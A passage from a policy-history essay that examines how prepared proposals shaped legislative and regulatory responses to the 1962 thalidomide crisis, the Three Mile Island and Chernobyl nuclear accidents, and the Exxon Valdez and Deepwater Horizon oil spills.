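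If he was right, the requirement to show safety before sale was a late addition to a bill about many other things. That would count against the prediction that the main mechanism of a post-accident law can be traced to an earlier proposal. In 1962, the main mechanism had already been in writing for at least fifteen months. In both cases, though, Congress already had a large bill before it at the time of the accident, and members could add to it far faster than they could have written a new one.

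### Staff, trials and old drugs

The FDA's staff grew at the same time, though probably not because of thalidomide. On 1 August 1962, House and Senate negotiators agreed to the full 25 percent staff increase that Kennedy had recommended, the largest in the agency's history. Negotiators normally meet after each chamber has approved its own sum, so Kennedy almost certainly made the request before the *Post* story. The direct response to thalidomide was a shorter-lived effort to recover the drug from American clinics and medicine cabinets, which Kennedy said occupied nearly 200 FDA employees.

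The changes to the rules for trials lasted longer. From 1963 the FDA required companies to submit their animal results and a trial plan before they tested a new drug on people. The law also ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because a deadline had passed.

The FDA had cleared the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 for safety alone. Congress gave their makers two years before the agency could withdraw approval for lack of evidence that the drugs worked. It exempted established drugs that had never needed clearance, as long as the makers added no new claims. In 1966 the FDA commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 worked. This large research effort began four years after the policy window, when thalidomide was no longer news, because the statute required it.

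### The dispute over lost drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cost patients far more than it saved them. He counted the money people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs as a benefit, and the value of effective drugs that companies never introduced as a cost. To estimate the cost, he projected how many new chemical entities would have reached the market each year if earlier trends had continued. Mulligan (2022) restates the result as 16 a year instead of 41, or about 60 percent fewer. Peltzman put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

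Peltzman found that the new drugs approved after the law were no better on average than earlier ones, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). If there were fewer new drugs because the law was keeping out ineffective ones, as intended, their average quality should have risen. The profile also reports his finding that the cost of developing a drug had doubled.

Peltzman's estimate is less secure than it looks because the law and the thalidomide scandal arrived together, and the scandal alone could have made companies and doctors warier of new compounds. His comparison with Britain partly addresses this, because thalidomide had been sold there and companies and doctors had good reason to be wary too. American drug introductions fell by 54 percent relative to British ones. But Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without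 new regulation and may understate the law's effect. Counting new chemicals also gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, and the argument soon spread beyond economists. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" the policy community gave attempts to evaluate the law. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, supported part of Peltzman's case. They found that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Kefauver had started his inquiry because he thought a few large companies had too much of the market, but the law that carries his name, passed without his patent measures, may have strengthened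 their position.

Critics still dispute the law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That description does not fit the efficacy rule, which officials and senators had discussed at length before anyone in Congress was alarmed. It better fits the clause on animal tests, which the Senate added less than six weeks after the *Post* story.

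## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

When a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted in March 1979, Congress had no reactor safety bill before it comparable to the drug bill it was already considering when the thalidomide news broke in 1962. The Carter administration's latest nuclear licensing bill, from 1978, had aimed to get plants approved faster. The accident drew enormous attention but led to little new law. American reactors still changed a great deal over the next few years, partly because their owners feared for the industry's survival. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, governments adopted two treaties within five months, working from existing guidelines.

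### The accident and its disputed harm

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* traces the accident to a pump failure at about 4 a.m. on 28 March. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. An instrument indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They also had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

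*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s historian, recounts a similar chain of events in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, then wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clearer instructions. He wrote it 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the company did not send new instructions.

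Very little radiation escaped. The two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island gave 0.7 as one estimate of the additional cancer deaths to expect among those two million. To turn this average into probabilities, it used the Poisson distribution, which applies when a great many people each run a tiny, independent risk:

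P(k deaths) = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^k / k!

The formula gives a 50 percent chance of no deaths, a 35 percent chance of one and a 12 percent chance of two. The commission expected about 325,000 people in the same population to die of cancer from other causes, give or take 1,000, so nobody could detect one or two extra deaths.

For the same reason, no survey could prove that the accident had killed nobody. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented a group that had long opposed the plant, told a House subcommittee that hundreds or even thousands of people might die. Critics had a stronger argument about the early radiation readings, which came from helicopters and 20 utility-owned meters because the NRC did not install its own 37 ground-level meters until the fourth day.

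Researchers argued about the health data for two decades. In 1990 a team that included Jan Beyea, a prominent critic of nuclear power, found no convincing evidence that the releases had affected cancer rates. Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 1997 and concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased. A University of Pittsburgh team then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. In 2002 it reported virtually no difference between observed and expected cancers through 1998. On balance, this evidence suggests no detectable effect on cancer. The commission concluded that the most serious health effect was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived.

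The extent of the damage to the reactor was also unknown for years. A few days after the accident, the NRC estimated that 2 to 15 percent of the core had been damaged and that hardly any fuel had melted. Engineers did not get strong evidence of melting until 1985, and by 1988 they estimated that about half the core had melted. Carter and Congress therefore chose their response without knowing how bad the accident had been.

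### Attention without much law

An antinuclear rally in Washington on 6 May 1979 drew at least 65,000 people, more than any earlier American protest against nuclear power. Support for building more plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979 in polls for the *New York Times* and CBS, while opposition rose from 21 to 41 percent. But a Gallup poll taken the same week found 65 percent against closing all the operating reactors.

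The investigating commission is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House kept strong supporters and opponents of nuclear power off the commission. Its twelve members reported on 30 October 1979 and made 44 recommendations.

Investigations of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment. Operators had shallow training and confusing procedures. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The Kemeny Commission also argued that more regulation could make plants less safe, because the rules had become so complex that companies treated compliance as safety. It wanted to replace the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single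 administrator.

White House staff endorsed 38 of the recommendations but opposed this one, partly because no key member of Congress supported it. Carter instead removed Joseph Hendrie as NRC chairman and proposed to give future chairmen more power. He also supported the pause in licensing that the NRC had already begun, but urged the agency to end it within six months. A proposed moratorium on new construction permits had narrowly failed to win a majority on the Kemeny Commission.

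Congress held many hearings but changed the law little. In July 1979 the Senate narrowly rejected, three times, proposals to let the NRC provide emergency plans for states that refused to cooperate, which opponents considered an intrusion on the states. The main statute was the NRC's spending authorisation act of June 1980. Among other things, it raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The NRC had recently cited Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, for 148 violations, but the old limits reduced the fine from $725,000 to $155,000.

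Disagreement over nuclear power probably explains much of this. Both sides had organised before the accident, as the even balance in Birkland's witness counts suggests. Many critics wanted to stop construction or close plants, and supporters wanted to keep building. A stricter safety statute was neither side's first choice, so no strong group was ready to campaign for one.

### The regulator's action plan

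The NRC could make many reforms without Congress because it already had the power to set conditions for reactor licences. It published its reforms in an action plan in May 1980. Plants had to make their instruments easier to read, improve supervision and deal better with hydrogen, which had caused a false alarm about an explosion during the accident. Each plant got a direct telephone line to NRC headquarters. Senior operators faced stricter licensing requirements, and all operators trained more on simulators. A new NRC office analysed operating data from all the plants so that a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed again.

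Some of these reforms had been started or recommended before the accident. The NRC had set up a resident inspector programme in 1977, and after the accident expanded it until at least two inspectors worked full-time at every plant. It also adopted emergency planning zones around each plant, with a radius of about 10 miles for direct exposure to radiation and about 50 miles for contaminated food. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended the same distances in December 1978, and Walker notes that the commissioners agreed on them without much discussion.

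The regulator had prepared less on operator training and control room design, where the accident had exposed the worst faults. It took some first steps quickly, but it had to commission long-term research on human factors, and it argued for years over how far it should prescribe training and education. Congress had been similarly unprepared on drug trials in 1962.

Reform required more staff and money. The NRC hired 146 inspectors, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, and then more as its budget grew significantly between 1979 and 1981. Research on severe accidents also expanded, and researchers studied the wrecked reactor. Its cleanup took until 1990 and cost about $1 billion. The Japanese government and nuclear industry paid about $18 million of this in return for information and training for their engineers. A five-year, $9 million international project, completed in 1993,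 examined why the steel vessel around the core had not failed. Researchers concluded that the vessel was stronger than experts had believed, but could not tell how close it had come to failing.

Utilities bore much of the cost of the new rules. The Nation cites a 1995 study that found nuclear plants "substantially less profitable" afterwards. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some nearly complete. The accident was only one of the causes. The industry had been in trouble since the mid-1970s, and Walker also blames weak demand for electricity, high interest rates, cost overruns and, in some cases, very poor construction.

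### Inspectors paid by the industry

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee to coordinate their response. The committee soon set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which studied the accident's technical causes and, according to the National Academies, coordinated the industry's technical response. It also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspected how companies ran their plants.

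INPO's leaders explained their plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a March 1980 meeting, recorded in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). INPO's chairman, William Lee, dated the idea to April and May 1979. The industry had already created INPO by October 1979, when the Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards and cited the "recently created" INPO as a possible way to do so.

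INPO may not fit the expectation that managers will turn to existing plans, since Lee mentioned no earlier plan for it. But it could recruit experienced people from elsewhere. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, and its advisory council included a veteran of aviation safety and two former members of the Kemeny Commission. The utilities turned the idea into a working organisation in less than a year.

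INPO began operations in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million from the utilities and plans for 200 professional staff. By the March meeting it had 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and had formed two of a planned six evaluation teams. Wilkinson said the teams would examine each plant's management, training, maintenance, radiological controls and emergency preparation. He wanted every team to include someone on loan from a utility, who would take home what they learned from seeing good and bad plants.

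Lee explained to the NRC that competing companies would pay for this because they had come to understand their "interdependence", since a serious accident at any plant could threaten all of them. Every utility therefore had a reason to want the others inspected, but a badly run utility could still hope to avoid the expense of improving, so INPO needed ways to press its members. One was a planned arrangement with a new insurance group, under which INPO would certify which utilities could insure themselves against the cost of replacement power after an accident. Replacement power was the largest part of the $1 billion to $2 billion that the Kemeny Commission estimated Three Mile Island would cost, so utilities had good reason to want this cover. INPO also rated the plants, and executives disliked doing badly in front of their peers.

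Walker reports that the industry's leaders also wanted to limit the NRC's role in judging how they managed their plants. But the threat of more regulation can make self-regulation stricter, since the NRC would not have held back if the industry's own inspectorate had been weak.

Plants did perform better. They produced power only 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s, but about 70 percent a decade later. Automatic emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell consistently after the mid-1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC's new rules took effect over the same period. The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO and the NRC worked best together. In 1987, investigators discovered that operators there routinely slept on duty. The NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO successfully pressed the utility's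 board to replace its chief executive.

The arrangement has lasted beyond the emergency that produced it, but it still depends on companies wanting to join. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several companies developing new reactors are reluctant to join.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

On 26 April 1986 the operators of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a safety system. They had turned off the emergency cooling and withdrawn nearly all the control rods. They lost control of the reactor, and explosions blew the roof off the reactor building, which had no strong containment structure. About 7 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, according to Walker, compared with fewer than 20 at Three Mile Island. Thirty-one plant employees and emergency workers died within a short time. The Soviet authorities moved about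 116,000 people that year and more than 200,000 later.

The harm from Chernobyl was visible and extended beyond the Soviet Union. Fallout spread over much of Europe, and officials in Sweden, Poland, Austria and elsewhere ordered the destruction of some milk, meat and crops. The Soviet government had not warned any of these countries. It admitted the accident only after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the radiation on 28 April and Sweden pressed for an explanation. No general treaty required a government to tell its neighbours about such a release.

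The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, was well placed to produce an international agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members, and its staff could draft treaties as well as analyse reactors. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA had relied on voluntary cooperation. From 1982 it sent teams to review safety at plants whose governments invited them, and it published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on information exchange in 1985. After Chernobyl, government experts met in Vienna for about four weeks in July and August 1986 to negotiate two conventions. The IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

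The table sets out what these conventions required, along with the broader safety treaty that followed in 1994.

| Convention | Earlier IAEA text | Main duties | Left to each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification, 1986 | Guidelines on reportable events, planning and information exchange, 1985 | Notify affected states and the IAEA of a significant release across borders, and send details | Whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons |
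| Assistance, 1986 | Guidelines on mutual emergency assistance, 1984 | Decide promptly on a request for help and follow common terms for giving it | Whether to provide any help |
| Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Fundamental safety principles, 1993 | License and regulate power plants, review their safety and report to other parties | Detailed technical standards |

The 1985 *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange in a Transboundary Release of Radioactive Materials* covered three subjects, two of which became duties in the Early Notification Convention. The convention's opening articles define the accidents that a government must report, and Article 5 lists the information to send, such as the time and place, the likely cause, the amount and composition of the release, and the weather. The third subject, integrated planning, meant that neighbouring countries would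 prepare for an accident together. The convention does not require this and only invites governments to consider further arrangements among themselves.

The 1984 guidelines offered terms that governments could agree on before an emergency, because negotiating during one could delay the arrival of doctors and equipment. The Assistance Convention put such terms into a multilateral agreement. It settles who directs foreign teams, who pays them, what legal immunities they have and who deals with claims for damage.

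Both treaties took their main mechanism from the prepared texts. The principal change was that the conventions bound the governments that joined them, whereas the guidelines had been voluntary. The weaker provisions also show what governments would not accept. Each government decides for itself whether a release could matter for safety in another country and therefore requires notification. A government asked for help must answer promptly but can refuse.

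Governments agreed easily on notice and aid because providing them requires little until an accident happens, and any country might one day need them. A duty to run reactors safely applies every day, can require expensive changes to existing plants, and lets foreigners question how a government regulates its own industry. Governments did not adopt such duties until the Convention on Nuclear Safety of June 1994. It requires parties to give their regulator effective independence from the promotion of nuclear power, make licence holders primarily responsible for safety, prepare emergency plans, and submit reports for other parties to review. It does not set detailed standards or provide for penalties, and it covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. This convention too drew on an existing text, since many of its duties follow safety principles that the IAEA had published the year before.

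Three Mile Island led to regulatory reform within one country and, above all, to an industry that inspected itself, while Chernobyl led to quick treaties that left reactor safety to each government. The reach of the harm explains much of the difference. American utilities could reduce the risk of another Three Mile Island by inspecting one another, but no company could make a foreign government report a release. But Chernobyl also persuaded reactor operators around the world that they shared a reputation, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with peer reviews modelled on INPO's.

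### Prepared texts or Soviet policy?

Chatham House, a London research institute, cites Chernobyl in a study of how governments might respond to an AI crisis. It claims that the disaster forced governments to accept binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and it partly credits the IAEA for providing a place to negotiate. It remains unclear how much the prepared guidelines mattered, because they had been available for more than a year before the accident and governments had not made them binding.

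On another reading, the decisive change took place in Moscow. The Soviet government had concealed an accident whose fallout its neighbours could measure, and it needed to repair its reputation. Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since 1985, was also beginning a policy of greater openness. In a televised speech on 14 May 1986, he proposed an international system for prompt warning and information after nuclear accidents. In late August, Soviet experts gave a detailed account of the disaster at an IAEA meeting. A convention on early notification addressed the main criticism of the Soviet Union without requiring it to close or rebuild any reactors.

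In Kingdon's terms, this reading attributes the treaties mostly to the political stream, and the chronology supports it. The guidelines did not change between 1985 and 1986, while Soviet policy did. The safety convention came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments had begun to worry about the reactors it left behind. But Soviet willingness alone does not explain the form of the treaties or how negotiators finished them in four weeks. The guidelines probably affected the content and speed of the agreements more than whether governments would sign them.

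The response to the 2011 Fukushima accident supports giving politics this much weight. The accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents. By then the IAEA had more experience and several treaties to build on, but its member states agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

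## Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after failing for fourteen years to pass a similar bill. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days and released about 206 million gallons by the government's estimate, nearly nineteen times as much as the tanker spilled. Congress held dozens of hearings but passed no comparable law on drilling safety. The two spills are more comparable than Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because they involved the same country and policy area.

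### Fourteen years of failed bills

In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Jones (1989) recounts the history of the earlier bills, which he had sponsored from the start. Walter Jones was a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House committee on shipping and fisheries. The first bill came from the Ford administration in July 1975. Jones's committee approved a version in every Congress after that, and the House passed a version in five of those Congresses.

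The bills were about compensation. Under a 1970 law, a spiller had to repay the government's clean-up costs up to a low limit, and a small federal fund was supposed to cover the rest. That fund held $7.3 million in June 1989, when Exxon had already spent over $200 million in Alaska. Separate funds with their own rules covered oil from the Alaskan pipeline, offshore platforms and deepwater ports. The House wanted to replace most of this with a single fund, which would pay victims whose losses exceeded the spiller's liability or who did not know whose oil had harmed them. In the 1976 version, a fee of up to three cents a barrel would have raised $200 million for the fund.

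The main obstacle was disagreement over pre-emption, whether the federal law should override state laws on the same subject. Several coastal states had their own funds and liability rules, some stricter than the federal ones. The House wanted a single national system that claimants and insurers could easily understand, but the Senate did not want to override the states' laws.

Two international conventions guaranteed compensation after tanker spills but limited what shipowners had to pay, and joining them would have overridden stricter American rules. In 1984 diplomats agreed to raise the maximum compensation in stages to $260 million per spill. The Reagan administration, which had opposed the House bills, then supported one. In 1986 Senator George Mitchell of Maine got a very different bill through the Senate, which left state laws alone and put no limit on the liability of ships. Negotiators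 tried until the last minutes of the session to reconcile it with the House version, but failed.

Twice before, a large spill had failed to break the deadlock even though a bill was ready. In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* grounded near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a bill nine months later by 322 to 59, but the Senate did not pass its own until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, which left no time to negotiate. In June 1979 a well in Mexican waters blew out and caused the largest spill up to then. The House passed another bill in 1980 by 288 to 11, but by then attention had shifted to toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State. Congress dropped the oil provisions from that year's Superfund law and used it to deal with hazardous waste.

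### From the grounding to the signature

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground less than three months into a two-year Congress. Photographs of oiled birds and sea otters "both shocked and galvanized the nation", according to the federal ocean agency NOAA (2015). On 21 June 1989, about three months after the spill, Jones's House committee approved a new bill, H.R. 1465, with a fund of $1 billion per spill. Jones conceded that it resembled the earlier bills in many respects. The committee had also voted 26 to 16 to keep overriding state liability laws, the issue that had blocked every previous bill.

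The Senate debated its version in early August. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that this version would raise a tanker's liability from $150 to $500 a ton. Senators also removed a proposed $100 million limit on clean-up costs after spills from offshore platforms, so platform operators remained liable for all of these costs.

Progress then slowed. Congressional aides spent months on the less controversial points, and negotiators from the two chambers did not meet until 25 April 1990. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, oil lobbyists had welcomed the delay as a chance to win changes, but the delay only allowed time for more tanker accidents. Jones had already listed new spills in Narragansett Bay, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel.

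In late June the negotiators decided that the United States would not join the conventions. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Senate's delegation unanimously opposed joining because it considered the liability limits too low and wanted to protect stricter state and federal laws. The Bush administration had favoured the House's approach. Tanker owners were already boycotting American ports to avoid unlimited liability, and the decision strengthened the boycott, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Solons reject tanker accord boycott grows*.

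The Senate adopted the final text by 99 to 0 on 2 August 1990 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 518*), and the House followed by 360 to 0 the next day (Voteview). President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, 512 days after the grounding, whereas the drug law of 1962 was signed 87 days after the first newspaper story.

The unanimous votes are weak evidence of the spill's effect, since the House had passed earlier bills by large majorities. House negotiators made the decisive change when they gave up pre-emption. The cost of the spill had made their position harder to defend. The cleanup eventually cost more than $2 billion, and the highest compensation under the conventions would have covered only about an eighth of that. Mitchell, who led the opposition to pre-emption, had also become Senate majority leader in January 1989, two months before the spill. The spill and his promotion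 both favoured the Senate's side, and the record does not show which mattered more.

The table compares the Act with what Congress had considered before the spill.

| Provision | Before March 1989 | Act of August 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | In House bills since 1976; Congress had approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel in 1986 but had not put it into force | Up to $1 billion per spill, from a tax of 5 cents a barrel |
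| Liability up to a limit, and without limit after gross negligence | In the 1976 House bill | Kept, with higher limits |
| State liability laws | Overridden in House bills, untouched in the Senate's 1986 bill | Untouched |
| International conventions | In several House bills | Rejected |
| Double hulls | Absent from the bills Jones describes | Required on most oil tankers and barges |

The compensation system came almost entirely from older bills, which fits the prediction about prepared proposals. Double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea, were new to this legislation, though not necessarily a new idea. They entered the debate after Jones and other House Democratic leaders decided in the summer of 1989 to widen the compensation bill to include prevention. The Senate's bill did not require them, but Senate negotiators proposed a requirement in 1990. MarineLink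 reported that the Bush administration resisted for quite some time before supporting a gradual phase-out of single-hulled tankers. According to the National Academies, this was the first time Congress had effectively recognised that better ship design could reduce the oil lost in an accident. Legislators added the requirement to a large bill that was already moving, as they had with the rules on drug trials in 1962.

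### The 2010 bills

The Deepwater Horizon drew at least as much attention from Congress as the Exxon Valdez had. By early November 2010, committees had held at least 63 hearings and members had introduced more than 150 proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010). President Obama had signed three bills with oil spill provisions. One let the Coast Guard draw more money for the response, and another provided $94 million for spill programmes. The third was a Coast Guard bill introduced seven months before the explosion. Its spill provisions mostly concerned ships, and included a requirement for tug escorts for some tankers in Prince William Sound.

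The main House bill also predated the spill. Representative Nick Rahall of West Virginia introduced the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act in September 2009 to change how the government leased federal land and waters for energy. A House summary, *H.R. 3534* (2010), describes what members added after the explosion. Companies would need to get independent certification of critical equipment and show they could deal with a blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well. The bill would also remove the limit on liability for offshore spills and restrict the jobs inspectors could take in the industry.

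Most of the safety rules came from a separate Blowout Prevention Act, which Representative Henry Waxman introduced on 29 June. The House energy committee approved it by 48 to 0. The CLEAR Act, which combined it with the liability changes, conservation funding and new charges on oil companies, passed the full House on 30 July by only 209 to 193, according to the League of Conservation Voters. *Legislative Bulletin* (2010), a briefing for House conservatives, attacked the combined bill as an energy tax of at least $22 billion over ten years. Committee members could still have opposed the Blowout Prevention Act on the floor, but their unanimous vote suggests that blowout rules alone had a better chance than the package.

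The Senate never voted on the CLEAR Act. Majority leader Harry Reid introduced his own spill bill on 28 July but postponed it on 3 August because he lacked the 60 votes he needed, according to Salon's *Senate Democrats delay vote on spill, energy bill* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall* reported that opponents objected mainly to removing a $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability. The limit, which applied to damages and not to clean-up costs, came from the 1990 Act and was part of the settlement that had made that law possible. Jones's committee had put the same figure in a bill in 1987.

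Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, argued in *The demise of the spill bill* that unlimited liability would drive small and medium-sized companies out of offshore drilling. She proposed letting the president set a limit for each project based on its depth and safety record, backed by a shared pool of industry money. A compromise was therefore conceivable, but Congress did not reach one before the November election.

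### What changed without a safety statute

The Interior Department could reorganise its own agencies without Congress. Its Minerals Management Service had leased drilling sites, regulated safety and collected the government's revenue, which gave it a reason to be lenient with the companies that paid it. In 2011 the department divided these tasks among three organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. The CLEAR Act had proposed almost the same division. Because no statute required the new structure, a later administration could change it.

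The new safety bureau did not propose its main rule on blowout preventers, the valves that should seal a well in an emergency, until April 2015. It issued the final version in 2016. The Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023. The double-hull requirement was more durable because it was in a statute and shipowners had to build ships to meet it.

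The one lasting law that Congress passed because of the spill was about money. The RESTORE Act, which Obama signed on 6 July 2012 as part of a transport bill, sends 80 percent of the civil penalties for the spill to a fund for the Gulf coast. The five Gulf states share 35 percent of the fund equally, and 30 percent goes to a new federal and state council for restoring ecosystems. The council distributes another 30 percent to the states according to their damage and population. The remaining 5 percent supports marine research and related work.

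Much of this had been on the agenda since the summer of 2010, when the CLEAR Act included a Gulf restoration programme and a fund financed by penalties. The law was therefore not a new proposal first considered two years after the event. But its supporters wrote it after the explosion, which is evidence against the idea that only proposals from before an event survive.

The fund's size depended on older law. The Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 after gross negligence. A federal judge found in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, and in January 2015 he put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, well below the government's estimate. The two rates gave these maximum penalties:

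3.19 million × $1,100 = $3.5 billion

3.19 million × $4,300 = $13.7 billion

In 2016 BP settled for $5.5 billion, and 80 percent of that, $4.4 billion, went to the fund. BP also agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion under the 1990 Act for damage to natural resources, according to *Offshore Oil Spills* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Research paid for by the polluters

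The 1990 Act had tried to create a steady national research effort. It set up a committee of federal agencies, chaired by the Coast Guard, to write a research plan that the National Academy of Sciences would review. Most of the money came from the oil tax that also supported the compensation fund. The Act also founded a small research institute in Cordova, Alaska, and at least four states started or expanded their own programmes. Texas has spent $1.25 million a year on spill research since 1991.

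A statute kept the federal programme in place for twenty years, but the programme declined once the spill was no longer news. GAO's *Federal Oil And Gas* (2011) found that the agencies' inflation-adjusted spending fell from $17.2 million in 2000 to $10.3 million in 2010. The committee met irregularly and had not revised its plan since 1997, even though drilling had moved into much deeper water.

After the 2010 spill, most of the new research money came from companies. In May, while the well was still leaking, BP pledged $500 million for a Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, about three times what federal agencies had spent on oil pollution research in the previous eleven years. Criminal settlements with BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, later provided another $500 million for a thirty-year Gulf Research Program at the National Academies. Transocean also paid $800 million into the RESTORE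 fund, bringing the total to about $5.2 billion. The 5 percent share for research and related work is about $260 million.

The *Exxon Valdez* settlement also paid for science, but on a smaller scale and with tighter conditions. Exxon agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims, and the officials who manage the money can fund only research that helps restore what the spill damaged. They plan to spend roughly $23 million over 20 years on Pacific herring, which have not recovered. BP's pledge and the National Academies' programme were not limited to restoration research, although they concentrated on the Gulf.

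Federal research also grew, but later. The agencies spent about $198 million between 2011 and 2017. That total includes $41 million from the Energy Department, which GAO's earlier figures left out, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Without that money, spending was $12.8 million in both 2011 and 2012, little more than before the explosion. It rose to $36.7 million in 2016, mostly because of the new safety bureau, and fell to $27.6 million in 2017.

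When the Deepwater Horizon spill began in 2010, Congress already had a research bill, which Representative Lynn Woolsey had introduced in June 2009. It would have created a competitive grant programme, put NOAA in charge of the committee and removed a $27.5 million cap on the 1990 Act's research funding. The House passed it on 21 July 2010, but it never became law. The largest research effort in the history of oil spills instead depended on one company's wish to repair its reputation and on how much money prosecutors could obtain from it. Such money can arrive quickly, but only when the polluter is rich and someone can hold it responsible.

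### Explaining the difference

The timing of the harm may help explain why Congress passed a law in 1990 but not after the 2010 spill. Visible harm does not explain the difference, because the 2010 spill killed people, lasted nearly three months and at its greatest extent oiled almost 1,100 miles of shoreline. But BP stopped the leak on 15 July, about two weeks before Reid introduced his bill, and was working to plug the well permanently when he postponed the vote. Senators could believe that the worst was over, which was harder to believe in 1989 and 1990 because new tanker spills kept occurring.

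Congress had no ready bill in 2010, but drafting was not what held it up. The House wrote detailed drilling rules and passed them 101 days after the explosion. In 1989 the oil spill specialists had a bill whose supporters already agreed on nearly everything except pre-emption and the conventions, whereas in 2010 members were arguing about liability, conservation money, taxes and a drilling ban all at once. This suggests that a prepared proposal helps mainly because years of argument have reduced the number of disputes left to settle, although even that had not been enough in the 1970s.

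Party control alone does not explain the different outcomes either. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on the 1990 Act, while in 2010 Democrats held the White House and both chambers. The electoral calendar is a more convincing explanation. Congress had 21 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill before the next Congress took over, but only about eight after the Deepwater Horizon spill, with an election after six. A bill that took 512 days, as the 1990 Act did, would have passed in September 2011, when Republicans controlled the House. After the election, the law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Oil Pollution Act* (2011), judged sweeping changes unlikely. By 2012, bills to encourage offshore drilling had advanced further than bills about spills, according to another Congressional Research Service report.

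The climate bill used up some of the little time available. Senate Democrats had hoped to pass a broad energy law that limited carbon emissions. They gave it up only on 22 July, when its lead sponsor, John Kerry, admitted that no Republican would vote for it, according to MPR News' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010). Roll Call's *Reid Punting on Oil Spill Bill* (2010) also describes a rift among Democrats over the carbon limit. Reid then had about two weeks to pass a narrower bill before the summer recess. But Republicans opposed that bill even without the carbon limit, so the climate bill was probably not the main reason the narrower bill failed.

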